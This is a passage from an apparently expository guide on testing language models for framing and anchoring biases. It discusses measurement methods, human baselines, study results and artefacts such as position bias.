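Mandel also added the word "exactly" to the disease problem. The share choosing the sure option was 59% in the gain frame and 43% in the loss frame, compared with 58% and 26% under the original wording. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, point out that this reduction in the framing effect was not statistically significant, with only about 38 people in each condition. They repeated the experiment with about 98 per condition and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn uses "exactly" in a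 yearly classroom version and got 63% and 25% from 250 responses over two years.

Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, also criticize the 64% figure. Mandel asked people how they had read the number immediately after asking them to choose, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice. When Claus put unrelated tasks between the two questions in a 2022 experiment, 79% reported an exact reading, and they too showed the framing effect. Claus and Walch then tested 52 students with the German word for "exactly" in both kinds of item. The students chose the sure plan in 52% of cases in the gain frame and 35% in the loss frame. In the attribute item, 92% approved more money for a team described as having exactly 30 successes in 50 projects, compared with 65% when it was described as having exactly 20 failures.

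The "at least" reading therefore probably explains little of the effect in people. A more serious problem is that the sure option states only half of its outcome. When Mandel stated both halves, for example that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the frame no longer affected people's choices, which agrees with the older experiments Kühberger reviewed. But DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the test from *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* with 1,697 American adults. The 477 who chose between completely described options still showed a framing effect. The earlier experiments may have been too small to detect it.

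Testers can run the item in three forms with little work and without first settling this dispute: with bare numbers, with "exactly" added, and with both halves stated in each frame. If adding "exactly" removes the shift, the model was probably treating the numbers as minimums. If the shift remains with "exactly" but disappears when both halves are stated, the missing half was probably responsible. A shift that remains in all three forms is the hardest to attribute to either cause.

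Other words that modify the number can also change the result. Claus and Walch found the usual framing effect with "up to" and the reverse with "at most", although both set the same upper limit. They explain the reversal by saying that "at most 200 people will be saved" draws attention to the people who will not be.

### Three measures

The simplest measure compares how often the model takes the sure option in each frame:

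sure-option gap = share choosing it in the gain frame − share choosing it in the loss frame

For the disease problem, the gap was 50 percentage points. For an attribute item with a yes-or-no answer, the gap is the difference in the share giving the favourable answer, rather than in the share choosing the sure option.

Because a model can answer both versions of every item, the tester can also count how many answers change:

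change rate = number of items with different answers in the two frames / number of matched items

The third measure uses ratings, or the probability that the model gives to the sure option:

rating shift = average rating in the gain frame − average rating in the loss frame

The sure-option gap and the change rate can give opposite impressions of the same model. The table shows invented results for three models on 100 items.

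| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option in both frames | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Sure option only in the gain frame | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Sure option only in the loss frame | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Gamble in both frames | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| **Sure-option gap** | 30 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| **Change rate** | 30% | 60% | 0% |

Model A shows the classic framing effect. Model B changes its answer on more than half of the items, but its gap is zero because 30 changes in the expected direction cancel 30 in the opposite direction. The change rate shows that Model B is unstable because it adds the two kinds of change, whereas the gap subtracts one from the other. Model C's zeros are little evidence that it resists framing, because it never chose the gamble.

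The change rate has the opposite weakness, because it counts random variation as an effect. Suppose a model chooses the sure option with probability p in either frame, so that the frame makes no difference at all. Two independent answers then differ with probability

2 · p · (1 − p)

If a model picks one of two options with probability p, two independent answers to the same prompt will differ 50% of the time when p is 0.5 and 18% of the time when p is 0.9. The tester should therefore measure how often answers differ when the same prompt is repeated, and compare that with how often they differ between framings.

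In an early test, Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard a disease problem, and all three switched programmes when the frame changed. Bard was consistent when retested about five months later. But a model that chose at random would also switch half of the time, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence either way, and the test needs to be repeated. The prompts also asked the models to imagine being human, which may have encouraged them to imitate human answers.

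The rating shift captures framing effects too small to change a choice. For example, a model that rates the operation 6 out of 7 in the gain frame and 5 in the loss frame would recommend it both times. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel across items, so it helps to report the average absolute shift alongside the ordinary average.

### Asking whether to admit or to reject

*Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first larger framing tests. The model played a university admissions officer and read a student's profile, along with a note that about 30% of students usually get in. The prompt then asked either whether it would admit the student or whether it would reject them. The description of the student stayed the same, so the test changed only how the decision was framed.

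| Model | Admitted when asked about admitting | Admitted when asked about rejecting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.5% | 52.0% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-4 | 37.5% | 78.0% | −40.5 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.2% | 6.2% | −6.0 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2 points |

GPT-4 admitted twice as many students when asked whether it would reject them as when asked whether it would admit them, while GPT-3.5 admitted fewer. A tendency to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question could produce both results. A model that always answered "no" would admit nobody when asked about admitting and everybody when asked about rejecting, for a gap of −100 points. One that always answered "yes" would have a gap of +100. GPT-4's result looks like a milder case of always answering "no", and GPT-3.5's like a milder case of always answering "yes". Asking for the word "admit" or "reject" under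 both questions would help to separate such a tendency from a change in how the model judges the student.

Llama 2 7B had almost no gap because it rejected nearly every student, like Model C in the invented example but with the opposite answer. One attempted remedy added an example to the prompt showing the same student under both questions. With that prompt, Llama 2 7B's gap was only 0.4 points because it now admitted more than 99% of students. Echterhoff and colleagues marked such cases as failures to follow the instructions.

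A general warning against cognitive bias did not help GPT-4, whose gap grew slightly to −47 points. GPT-4 did much better when it first rewrote the question in a form that would not bias a reviewer and then answered the new version. It then admitted 27% of students under one question and 28% under the other. GPT-4's rewrites left the framing in 2.7% of its prompts, while GPT-3.5's left it in 17.2%.

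*Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) reuses the admissions design but describes its score as a difference in preference for riskier choices, which is a measure of risky-choice framing. Neither admitting nor rejecting a student is clearly the risky option, so the score should not count as evidence about risk-taking.

### Two frames in one prompt

Some tests labelled "framing" never change the frame. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper et al., 2025) illustrates framing bias with a choice between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as biased, because an 11% mortality rate means 89% of patients survive. The model's score is the share of its answers that are not biased in this sense.

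The two surgeons have different records, so a model can prefer one without treating equivalent descriptions differently. The item tests whether the model converts both figures to the same scale before comparing them. A model that doesn't may be responding to the positive wording, choosing 83 over 11 because it is the larger number, or favouring the last option.

The second surgeon may not even be the wrong choice. An operation can fail without killing the patient, so a surgeon with an 83% success rate could have a mortality rate of 5%. The intended answer follows only if every unsuccessful operation is fatal.

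The item can be turned into a framing test by using survival rates and asking twice:

| Version | First surgeon | Second surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% of patients die | 83% of patients survive |
| 2 | 89% of patients survive | 17% of patients die |

The first surgeon is better in both versions. A model that chooses the second surgeon in version 1 and the first surgeon in version 2 is following the positive wording. If it chooses the second surgeon both times, its mistake has a different cause.

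*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) also identifies framing from a single choice, by checking whether the model picks the option that the scenario describes favourably. Such scores can be useful for measuring reasoning errors, but they are not comparable with a sure-option gap or a change rate.

### Framing in high-stakes advice

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used the matched design at a much larger scale, with questions like those people might ask a chatbot. GPT-5 drafted 288 scenarios, and the researchers selected and refined 240 of them. These cover health care, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer problems. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. In another, the user is considering a treatment their doctor recommended.

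Each scenario appears with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome. At 60%, the gain frame gives a 60% chance that the action will lead to a good outcome, and the loss frame gives a 40% chance that it will not. Wording the loss frame as "a 40% chance of harm" would have described a different situation, since a treatment can fail to help without doing any damage. Two people checked that every pair described the same decision with the same odds.

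A third, neutral version gave the estimated probability of a positive outcome. Zhang and colleagues treat its results as secondary because it still mentions only the positive outcome. With four probabilities and three versions, the 240 scenarios make 2,880 prompts.

Seven models released between 2024 and 2026 answered each prompt in a separate conversation. They recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rated the risk of the action and their own confidence from 1 to 5. This gave 6,644 complete groups, each containing one model's valid answers to all three versions of a scenario at one probability. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss frames in 2,153 groups, or 32.4%.

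| Model | Changed recommendation | Direct switch between yes and no | Increase in risk rating under the loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

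GPT-4o-mini raises the average considerably. The other six models have a mean change rate of about 27%.

The model switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 42 groups. Every other change was to or from "uncertain", and most made the advice less favourable in the loss frame. In 1,301 groups, the model was uncertain in the gain frame and said "no" in the loss frame. In another 681, it said "yes" in the gain frame and became uncertain in the loss frame. Together these make up 92% of all changes, whereas Model B's changes cancelled out.

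A test that counted only direct reversals would have found an effect in 0.6% of groups and missed nearly all of this. The models might reverse more often if they had to choose between "yes" and "no", because many of the uncertain answers would then have to become one or the other, and the frame might determine which.

The effect of framing on the risk ratings also depended on the odds. With a 20% chance of success, the loss frame raised the rating by 0.54 points on average, but with an 80% chance it raised it by only 0.11, possibly because the models responded to the size of the number as well as to the wording. At 20%, the loss frame contains the figure 80% and the gain frame 20%, while at 80% they are reversed. That would be the same mixture of framing and anchoring that can affect the survival item, but the experiment was not designed to separate the two.

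### Comparison with ordinary variation

All of these answers came from models set to their least random output, but even then a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a more conversational style and ran every prompt three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers to the same prompt differed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to opposite frames differed in 34.3%. Random variation therefore accounts for only a small part of the changes between frames.

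The average change rate was also about the same with the conversational wording (34.2%) as with the original templates (36.8%) on the same scenarios, but the averages hide large differences between models. With conversational wording, the rate was 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas Gemini had the higher rate in the full test. The smaller set of scenarios may explain part of this reversal, but the reversal is still a reason not to rank models using a single set of templates.

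To check whether the frame changed how the advice read, and not just its label, three people rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which model or frame each came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating of how risky the response made the action seem rose from 3.24 in the gain frame to 3.51 in the loss frame. The average rating of how directly it guided the user rose from 3.23 to 3.55, presumably because "no" is more direct than "uncertain". The raters agreed only moderately, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their exact size.

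The human raters found no clear difference between frames in how certain the responses sounded, although the models rated their own confidence 0.35 points higher in the loss frame. Self-ratings are easy to collect, but they may not match what a reader notices. The models' risk ratings agreed more closely with the human ones, with a correlation of 0.70.

It is harder to say how much of the shift is a mistake. The user chose to mention the chance of failure, and a human adviser might take that as doubt. Most of the scenarios also leave out what the user could gain or lose, so there is often no correct recommendation. Still, a user who copies "a 40% chance of failure" from a leaflet has expressed no doubt, and may get less favourable advice than one whose leaflet gave the chance of success.

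### Restating the odds in a standard form

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on the same 32 scenarios. One was an instruction to work out both probabilities before answering and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative. It reduced the change rate from 34.2% to 22.8%. The other replaced the user's sentence with a standard one that gave both probabilities, such as a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome. This reduced the change rate to 6.7% and almost eliminated the difference in risk ratings.

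The second result is not very surprising, because both frames turn into the same standard sentence and the model receives the same prompt twice. The remaining 6.7% is about what repeated runs would produce, since they differed in 7.1% of comparisons. Replacing the probability sentence removed the difference, which confirms that the sentence caused it but doesn't show that the models had become any less sensitive to framing. DeKay's participants faced a stricter test, because their fully described options still differed in wording between the frames.

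The standard sentence may also create a framing effect, because it always puts the good outcome first. Reversing the two halves would show whether the order affects the advice. If it does, the remedy gives everyone consistent advice that still depends on an arbitrary choice of wording.

Consistency is still worth having for a company that runs an advice service, and rewriting one sentence takes little work. But the experiment started from sentences with a known structure, while real users mention odds in many ways or leave them vague. A program or model would have to find the probability and calculate its complement correctly, and GPT-3.5's incomplete rewriting in the admissions test suggests that weaker models may not do this reliably.

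## Comparing a model's shift with that of people

A model's score is easier to interpret alongside the human baseline, which is the size of the same effect in people. If a frame moves a model's choices by 30 percentage points, it matters whether the same frame moves people's choices by 10 points or by 50. These comparisons are easy to get wrong because the human figures vary a lot between experiments, and because a hundred answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred people.

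### Three sources of a baseline

The easiest source of human data is a published effect size, which a tester can look up in minutes. The best ones come from studies with thousands of participants. But a published figure averages over questions, anchors and answer formats that differ from the tester's own, and it is often in a unit that suits people better than models.

Testers can remove part of the mismatch by reusing questions whose original human answers are available. Lou and Sun did this when they gave GPT-4 the questions from the forecasting game. For anchoring, the largest collection is the Open Anchoring Quest dataset (OpAQ), the source of Owusu and Feldman's questions. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes 88,914 estimates that 21,359 people gave on 412 items. Each row holds one estimate and its anchor, with codes for features such as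 whether the anchor was openly random, unexplained or relevant to the question. A tester can pick out the people who saw a random number and apply the same formula to their answers as to the model's. The collection is better suited to the anchoring index than to measures that need unanchored answers.

Recruiting new participants to answer the same prompts as the model costs the most, but it is the only way to get human answers to newly written items. It also lets the tester match the wording, order and answer format. The drawbacks are that participants get tired, skim and remember the previous question, and some may paste the question into a chatbot.

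Any human baseline describes how a group of people answered a particular set of questions. Röseler and colleagues report no evidence that susceptibility to anchoring is a personal trait, so a person who is strongly influenced by an anchor on one question may well resist it on the next. Saying that a model is "as biased as the average person" therefore means little unless the questions are specified.

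### Where "0.4 to 0.6" comes from

Papers on language models sometimes quote a human anchoring index of 0.4 to 0.6. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* cites three studies of people for this range, but the studies don't support such a narrow one. The paper uses 0.4 as the minimum index for counting a model as anchored on its higher-or-lower questions.

The index comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). They collected estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchors, then set the anchors for other participants at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2022) reports a mean index of 0.49 for that study and 0.61 for its own forecasting game. In the remaining study, *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment* (Zong and Guo, 2022), people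 tried three products and estimated their prices.

| Study | Task | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| Jacowitz and Kahneman | Uncertain quantities | 0.49 (mean) |
| Yasseri and Reher | Forecasts in a mobile game | 0.61 (mean) |
| Zong and Guo | Price of virtual-reality glasses | 0.78 |
| Zong and Guo | Price of a body-fat scale | 0.82 |
| Zong and Guo | Price of a wireless headset | 0.48 |

Only two of these five figures fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The wheel experiment, with 0.36, falls below the range.

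The higher figures may partly reflect sensible use of information. Zong and Guo's anchors were about twice and half the real price, and a shopper who doesn't know what virtual-reality glasses cost could reasonably take such a figure as a hint. In the forecasting game, players had to use one of a limited number of keys to see the second hint, and Yasseri and Reher attribute their large index partly to the apparent relevance of the hints. These figures are therefore not a good baseline for a model that has read an irrelevant number in a sentence about a slot machine.

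Jacowitz and Kahneman's percentiles make anchors about equally extreme across questions, but the method is hard to apply to a model. If nearly all of a model's unanchored answers are the same, its 15th and 85th percentiles may be equal, and computing the index would then require dividing by zero. The tester can instead give the model the same anchors as people, though these may lie much further outside the model's range of answers than outside people's. Using the same anchors is usually better because it keeps the prompts the same, but the tester should then also report the spread of the model's unanchored answers.

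### Replications and meta-analyses

Psychologists mostly report a standardised effect size, which divides the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within them:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation within groups

Hedges' g is nearly the same measure, with a correction for small samples.

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) reports the results of the Many Labs project, which repeated 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Its four anchoring questions, on subjects such as the population of Chicago, produced effect sizes (d) from about 1.2 to 2.4, all larger than the original estimate of 0.93. The disease problem produced a framing effect in the same direction as the original, but d was about 0.6, roughly half the original 1.13. If about half of all choices are for the sure option, a d of 0.6 corresponds to a gap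 of just under 30 percentage points. A model with a gap smaller than the original 50 points is therefore not necessarily "less biased than people". The open Many Labs data contain 4,632 rows for the anchoring question about the height of Mount Everest, so a tester can calculate a baseline in feet or metres rather than rely on d.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 1,280 comparisons between high and low anchors, is the broadest summary of anchoring. It found an average g of 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). The interval is narrow because there are so many comparisons, but individual results vary widely, and about 94% of the variation between them is not due to sampling error. The meta-analysis also found evidence that the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, came from a different dimension than the answer, or appeared only incidentally.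 A sentence about a slot machine before a question about Gandhi's age arguably meets all three conditions. A model that hardly reacts to it may be no more resistant to anchoring than people are, in which case comparing its score with 0.825 would make it look far more resistant than it is.

The size of the anchoring effect measured in people also depends on study design. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a meta-analysis of legal decisions in which the average d was 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. The second figure is probably larger because studies without a control group compare a high anchor with a low one, so their d combines the effects of both anchors.

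For risky-choice framing, Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis found an average d of 0.31. *A Meta-Analytic Re-Appraisal of the Framing Effect* (Steiger and Kühberger, 2018) re-estimated it at 0.52 from the same literature, correcting for publication bias. Both analyses found that the effect depends heavily on task design, so there is no single human framing effect for a model to match.

### A hundred answers are not a hundred people

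People bring different knowledge, habits and attitudes to a question, but a hundred answers from one model come from the same trained network and differ only in the random choice of tokens. The closest human equivalent would be one person answering the question a hundred times and immediately forgetting each answer.

This limits what a significance test can show. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* reports t-tests on 100 answers per condition for most models. A tiny p-value from such a test is good evidence that the anchor shifts this model's answers to this exact prompt, but even collecting many more answers to the prompt would not show whether anchors shift its answers to other questions.

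For a claim about a model's behaviour across questions, the number of questions matters more than the number of answers. With 30 answers to each of 50 questions, the tester can average the 30 answers, calculate one shift per question, and estimate the uncertainty from the 50 shifts. Treating all 1,500 answers as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow. For a claim about language models in general, the unit of analysis is the model, and six models from three developers provide less evidence than six unrelated ones.

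The narrow spread of a model's answers also inflates standardised effects. Suppose the average estimate of the share of a country's farmland that is irrigated is 40% after a low anchor and 50% after a high one. The invented figures below differ only in how much the answers vary around those averages.

| Respondents | Shift | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 points | 20 points | 0.5 |
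| Model, more random sampling | 10 points | 5 points | 2 |
| Model, less random sampling | 10 points | 1 point | 10 |

The anchor shifted the model's answers and people's answers by the same amount. But d divides that shift by the standard deviation of the answers, so the model can seem either four or twenty times as biased as people, depending only on the sampling setting. If the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined.

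A comparable problem can arise between two groups of people. When different people see the two anchors, as in the table, d is 0.5. When the same people answer both versions, some researchers divide by the standard deviation of each person's change:

standard deviation of changes = s · √(2 · (1 − r))

Here s is the ordinary standard deviation and r is the correlation between a person's two answers. If s is 20 and r is 0.8, the result is 12.6, and the same 10-point shift gives an effect of 0.79. A model that answers both versions in separate conversations fits neither design exactly, because the same respondent answers twice but has no memory of the first version.

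Yasseri and Reher found that the choice of standard deviation can change how the shift varies with the distance between the anchors. When they divided the shift by the standard deviation of the control group, it grew with distance and then levelled off. But it grew and then fell when they used the standard deviation among people who had seen the anchors, because distant anchors made those people's answers vary more.

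Choices have a scale problem of their own. If a change of frame raises the share choosing the sure option from 50% to 60%, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5. If it raises the share from 89% to 99%, the odds rise from about 8 to 99, which is a twelvefold increase. A common conversion turns these ratios into d:

d = ln(odds ratio) · √3 / π

The two 10-point gaps then become 0.22 and 1.38. Both scales are valid, but a shift reported in points for the model can't be compared with one reported in d for people. Reporting raw shifts in the unit of the question, calculated with the same formula for both groups, avoids most of these problems.

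### Six models and 198 students

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) made the most recent direct comparison of models and people on risky-choice framing, in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They wrote four scenarios, in which a disease outbreak threatens 600 people, a reserve fund could lose $600,000, a storm threatens 600 machines and a wildfire threatens 600 hectares. The safe option saves a third of what is at risk for certain, and the gamble saves either everything or nothing. The chance that the gamble saves everything is one in three in two scenarios, and is given as a range from 10% to 50% in the other two. The models received every scenario in both a gain frame and a loss frame.

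In some conditions, a model could read more before it chose. It saw the titles of seven information cards, such as "Cost" and "Worst case", and then received the text of the ones it picked, up to a limit of two, three or four. Each model answered every version 30 times under each limit. The table gives the sure-option gap in percentage points, with every topic weighted equally in each frame.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
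|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, all six models chose the safe option much less often in the loss frame. With cards, the gap was smaller in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided before most of the runs that a gap would count as practically small only if its whole confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only two combinations met this criterion: GPT-4.1 with up to four cards and Qwen3 with up to two.

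The drop in the framing effect could have causes other than more information making models resistant to framing. Most of the added details on the cards counted against the gamble. Because the models already chose the safe option in at least 83% of gain-frame runs, these details could increase safe choices mainly in the loss frame, which would shrink the gap even if the models remained just as sensitive to the wording. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost. The models without cards answered in one step, whereas those with cards first had to choose what to read, so the change of format may explain part of the drop.

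For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the answer depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or odds. Across all versions of the scenarios, including paraphrases, its gap fell from 30 percentage points without cards to 8 with up to four. But in a statistical model that accounted for topic and version, the odds of a safe choice in the loss frame were about an eighth of those in the gain frame, both without cards and with up to four. The percentage gap shrank largely because nearly all the answers with up to four cards were safe choices.

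The gaps also depended on the scenario and wording. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak described as 400 certain deaths, the scenario closest to the published disease problem. The models may have recognised the problem or reacted to the mention of deaths. Without cards, the gap differed by up to 50 points between the original wording and two paraphrases, depending on the model.

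The human baseline came from 198 students at Penn State, who saw the same cards but only one frame for each scenario. They chose how many cards to open, up to four. In decisions made after opening at most one card, students chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. The difference, calculated from the unrounded percentages, was 19 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 30. It was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four, but those intervals were too wide to tell whether there was still an effect.

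Chandramouli and Gernand have good reasons not to conclude that the models are more susceptible than the students, even though the models shifted by 27 to 79 points and the students by 19. The students always saw the outbreak and the fund first, framed as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, framed as losses. Their 19 points therefore mix the effect of the wording with those of topic and order. The students may also have been tired by the end, since they opened at most one card in 54% of the loss decisions but only 28% of the gain decisions. As a result, the gain and loss figures behind the 19-point difference come from partly different people. Students also read each card before deciding whether to open another, while the models had to pick all of theirs from the titles.

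One of these differences can be removed by comparing only the four scenarios that the students saw, in the original wording. On those, each model's gap without cards was still at least 23 points. That lies within the students' interval, so at least the smallest model gaps could be the same size as the students' gap. The students' interval reflects variation between people, whereas the models' intervals mainly reflect variation between repeated answers. A fairer experiment would assign frames and card limits to the students at random.

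### Comparing patterns instead of averages

Two groups can have the same average shift for different reasons, so Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) compared people and models sentence by sentence in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*. Their dataset, WildFrame, starts from 1,000 sentences in Amazon reviews, half of them clearly positive and half clearly negative. GPT-4 added a clause with the opposite sentiment to each, such as a complaint about the price after praise for the product. Five crowd workers per sentence and eleven models then judged whether the combined text was positive or negative.

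This is framing in a much looser sense than in the disease problem. A complaint about the price is new information, so a reader who changes their verdict because of it is not being inconsistent. WildFrame shows whether models weigh mixed information as people do. That is related evidence, but it can't show whether models or people react differently to equivalent descriptions.

Each model's judgments correlated with the share of people who followed the added clause. The correlation was weakest for GPT-3.5 (0.52) and second weakest for GPT-4o (0.57). GPT-5-mini reached 0.61. Larger models matched people better in the Llama and Mistral families but worse in the Gemma family. People and ten of the eleven models followed a positive clause after a negative sentence more often than a negative clause after a positive sentence.

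A correlation measures whether the same sentences sway the model and people, but not how strongly. A model could follow the added clause far more often than people do and still have a high correlation. The best possible value is also below 1, because another five people would not give exactly the same answers as the first five. It would be more useful to compare 0.61 with the correlation between two groups of five people than with a perfect score.

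The disagreements between the model and people are more informative than the correlation. Where all five people agreed, GPT-5-mini sometimes treated a small complaint after strong praise as decisive, while people treated it as a caveat. In other cases, a grim statement was followed by an uplifting clause, such as a mention of childhood abuse followed by a chance for growth. People accepted the uplifting clause, but the model kept to the negative reading. Such differences could cancel out in an average.

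Lior and colleagues also had to check that their crowd workers had not used a chatbot, because otherwise the human baseline would partly measure models. The workers' answers varied more than the models' (variance 0.137 against 0.108), as one would expect from people. Eight graduate students also labelled 160 sentences under supervision, without access to a model. Their answers agreed with the models' about 2 percentage points more often than with the other people's, so agreement with models is weak evidence that a worker cheated.

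### What the baseline is for

The answers of a model that gives advice should not shift at all between equivalent descriptions, or after a number that carries no information. The human baseline only helps decide whether to use the model. If the gap between two wordings is 30 points for human advisers and 15 for the model, the model is an improvement, but the wording will still change the advice some people get.

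Researchers who use a model to stand in for survey respondents, however, need it to react to wording as people do. They might want to check whether a question is leading before running a survey, and a model that ignores the wording would hide the problem. The spread of the model's answers should match that of people, as well as the average shift. In the farmland example, the model with a standard deviation of 1 point had exactly the human shift but a d of 10. A researcher who planned a study from its answers would expect to need only a handful of participants. With the human d of 0.5, a standard calculation gives about 64 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

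Lior and colleagues suggest that human-like sensitivity to framing may also be desirable in education and mental health, and that resistance to it may be desirable in legal settings. The case for sensitivity is less convincing. A good tutor uses encouraging words because they know how pupils react to them, but the tutor's own assessment of an essay shouldn't depend on how someone else described it.

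Testers can measure the two abilities separately. They can ask the model for a recommendation under each frame and compare the difference between its answers with zero. They can also ask it to predict what share of people would choose the sure option under each frame, and compare the predicted gap with the human one. A model that did well on both tests could predict how a leaflet's wording would affect a patient without the wording changing its own recommendation.

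## Checking that the shift is not an artefact

A bias score can be large when a model has no bias, or zero when the bias is strong. These errors usually come from common features of language models, such as a preference for the first option on a list, and a few extra runs are enough to detect most of them.

### A preference for a letter or a position

Suppose a model ignores the content of the museum item and picks whichever plan comes first 80% of the time. It then chooses the sure plan this often:

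| | Sure plan listed first | Sure plan listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Loss frame | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Suppose a model picks the first-listed option 80% of the time, regardless of the frame. If a tester lists the sure plan first in the gain frame and second in the loss frame, the model will choose it 80% of the time in the gain frame and 20% in the loss frame. The tester will report a sure-option gap of 60 points, larger than the 50 points of the disease problem, even though the frame had no effect. Swapping the two orders would turn the gap into −60 points. Averaging over both orders in each frame gives the correct gap of zero.

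Choosing the order at random for each prompt can still produce a false framing effect in a small test. With 20 items, the sure plan might come first in 13 of the gain prompts and 7 of the loss prompts. The same model would then choose the sure plan 59% of the time in the gain frame and 41% in the loss frame, a gap of 18 points. Running every item in both orders prevents this.

With balanced orders, a model that always picks the first option scores 50% in both frames. The tester should therefore also report the flip rate, the share of items where the model chooses a different plan after the order changes. For this model, the flip rate is 100%.

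Framing items are especially exposed to this problem because their options are worth the same on average. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Its choice evidently depended on the content of the options, but it defaulted to "A" when they were close in value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to default to "B". The researchers interpret this habit as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a neutral answer, and treating such answers as a 50–50 preference helped them predict the models' other choices.

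Newer models show less position preference, at least on questions with a right answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer through all four positions in about 14,000 exam-style questions. In the worst of four prompt styles, the accuracy of the small Qwen3-1.7B varied by 56.9 points depending on the correct answer's position. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.2 to 8.1 points in English, but by as much as 20.8 in Chinese. Accuracy varied almost not at all for models that reason at length before answering.

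These figures may be too optimistic for framing tests, where no option is correct. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) examined models that return a decision instead of text, and found that order changed the answer more often when the model was less certain. It also changed the answer more often when there were more options, so an anchoring test with eleven options needs an order check too. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a related result by Tamba, who could detect position preference in four models only where their accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%. A model that passes an order check on easy questions may therefore fail one on framing items.

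### Answers with no room to move

When a model always chooses the sure plan, a gap of zero can hide a shift in its probabilities. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns a choice and a probability for each option. They gave it a classic framing problem and an edited version with a different scenario. Each problem had a gain frame and a loss frame, and they collected 250 responses for every combination of frame and option order.

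| | Original problem | Edited problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the certain option, gain frame | 100% | 100% |
| Chose the certain option, loss frame | 97% | 100% |
| Change in the risky option's probability under the loss frame | +34.3 points | −10.7 points |

Jev's choices hardly change with the framing. All 15 of its risky choices came from the original problem's loss frame with the risky option listed first, so even the 3-point gap depended on the order of the options. Its probabilities, however, clearly depend on the wording. In the original problem, the loss frame made the risky option much more likely, as it does in people, but not quite likely enough to change most of the choices. In the edited problem, the loss frame made the risky option less likely. Because the two problems gave opposite results, they are not evidence that framing generally shifts Jev in the same direction as people.

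A shift in probability can matter even if the choice stays the same, because software may act on the probability. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the chosen option has a probability of at least 80%. A drop from 83% to 77% would send the request to a human.

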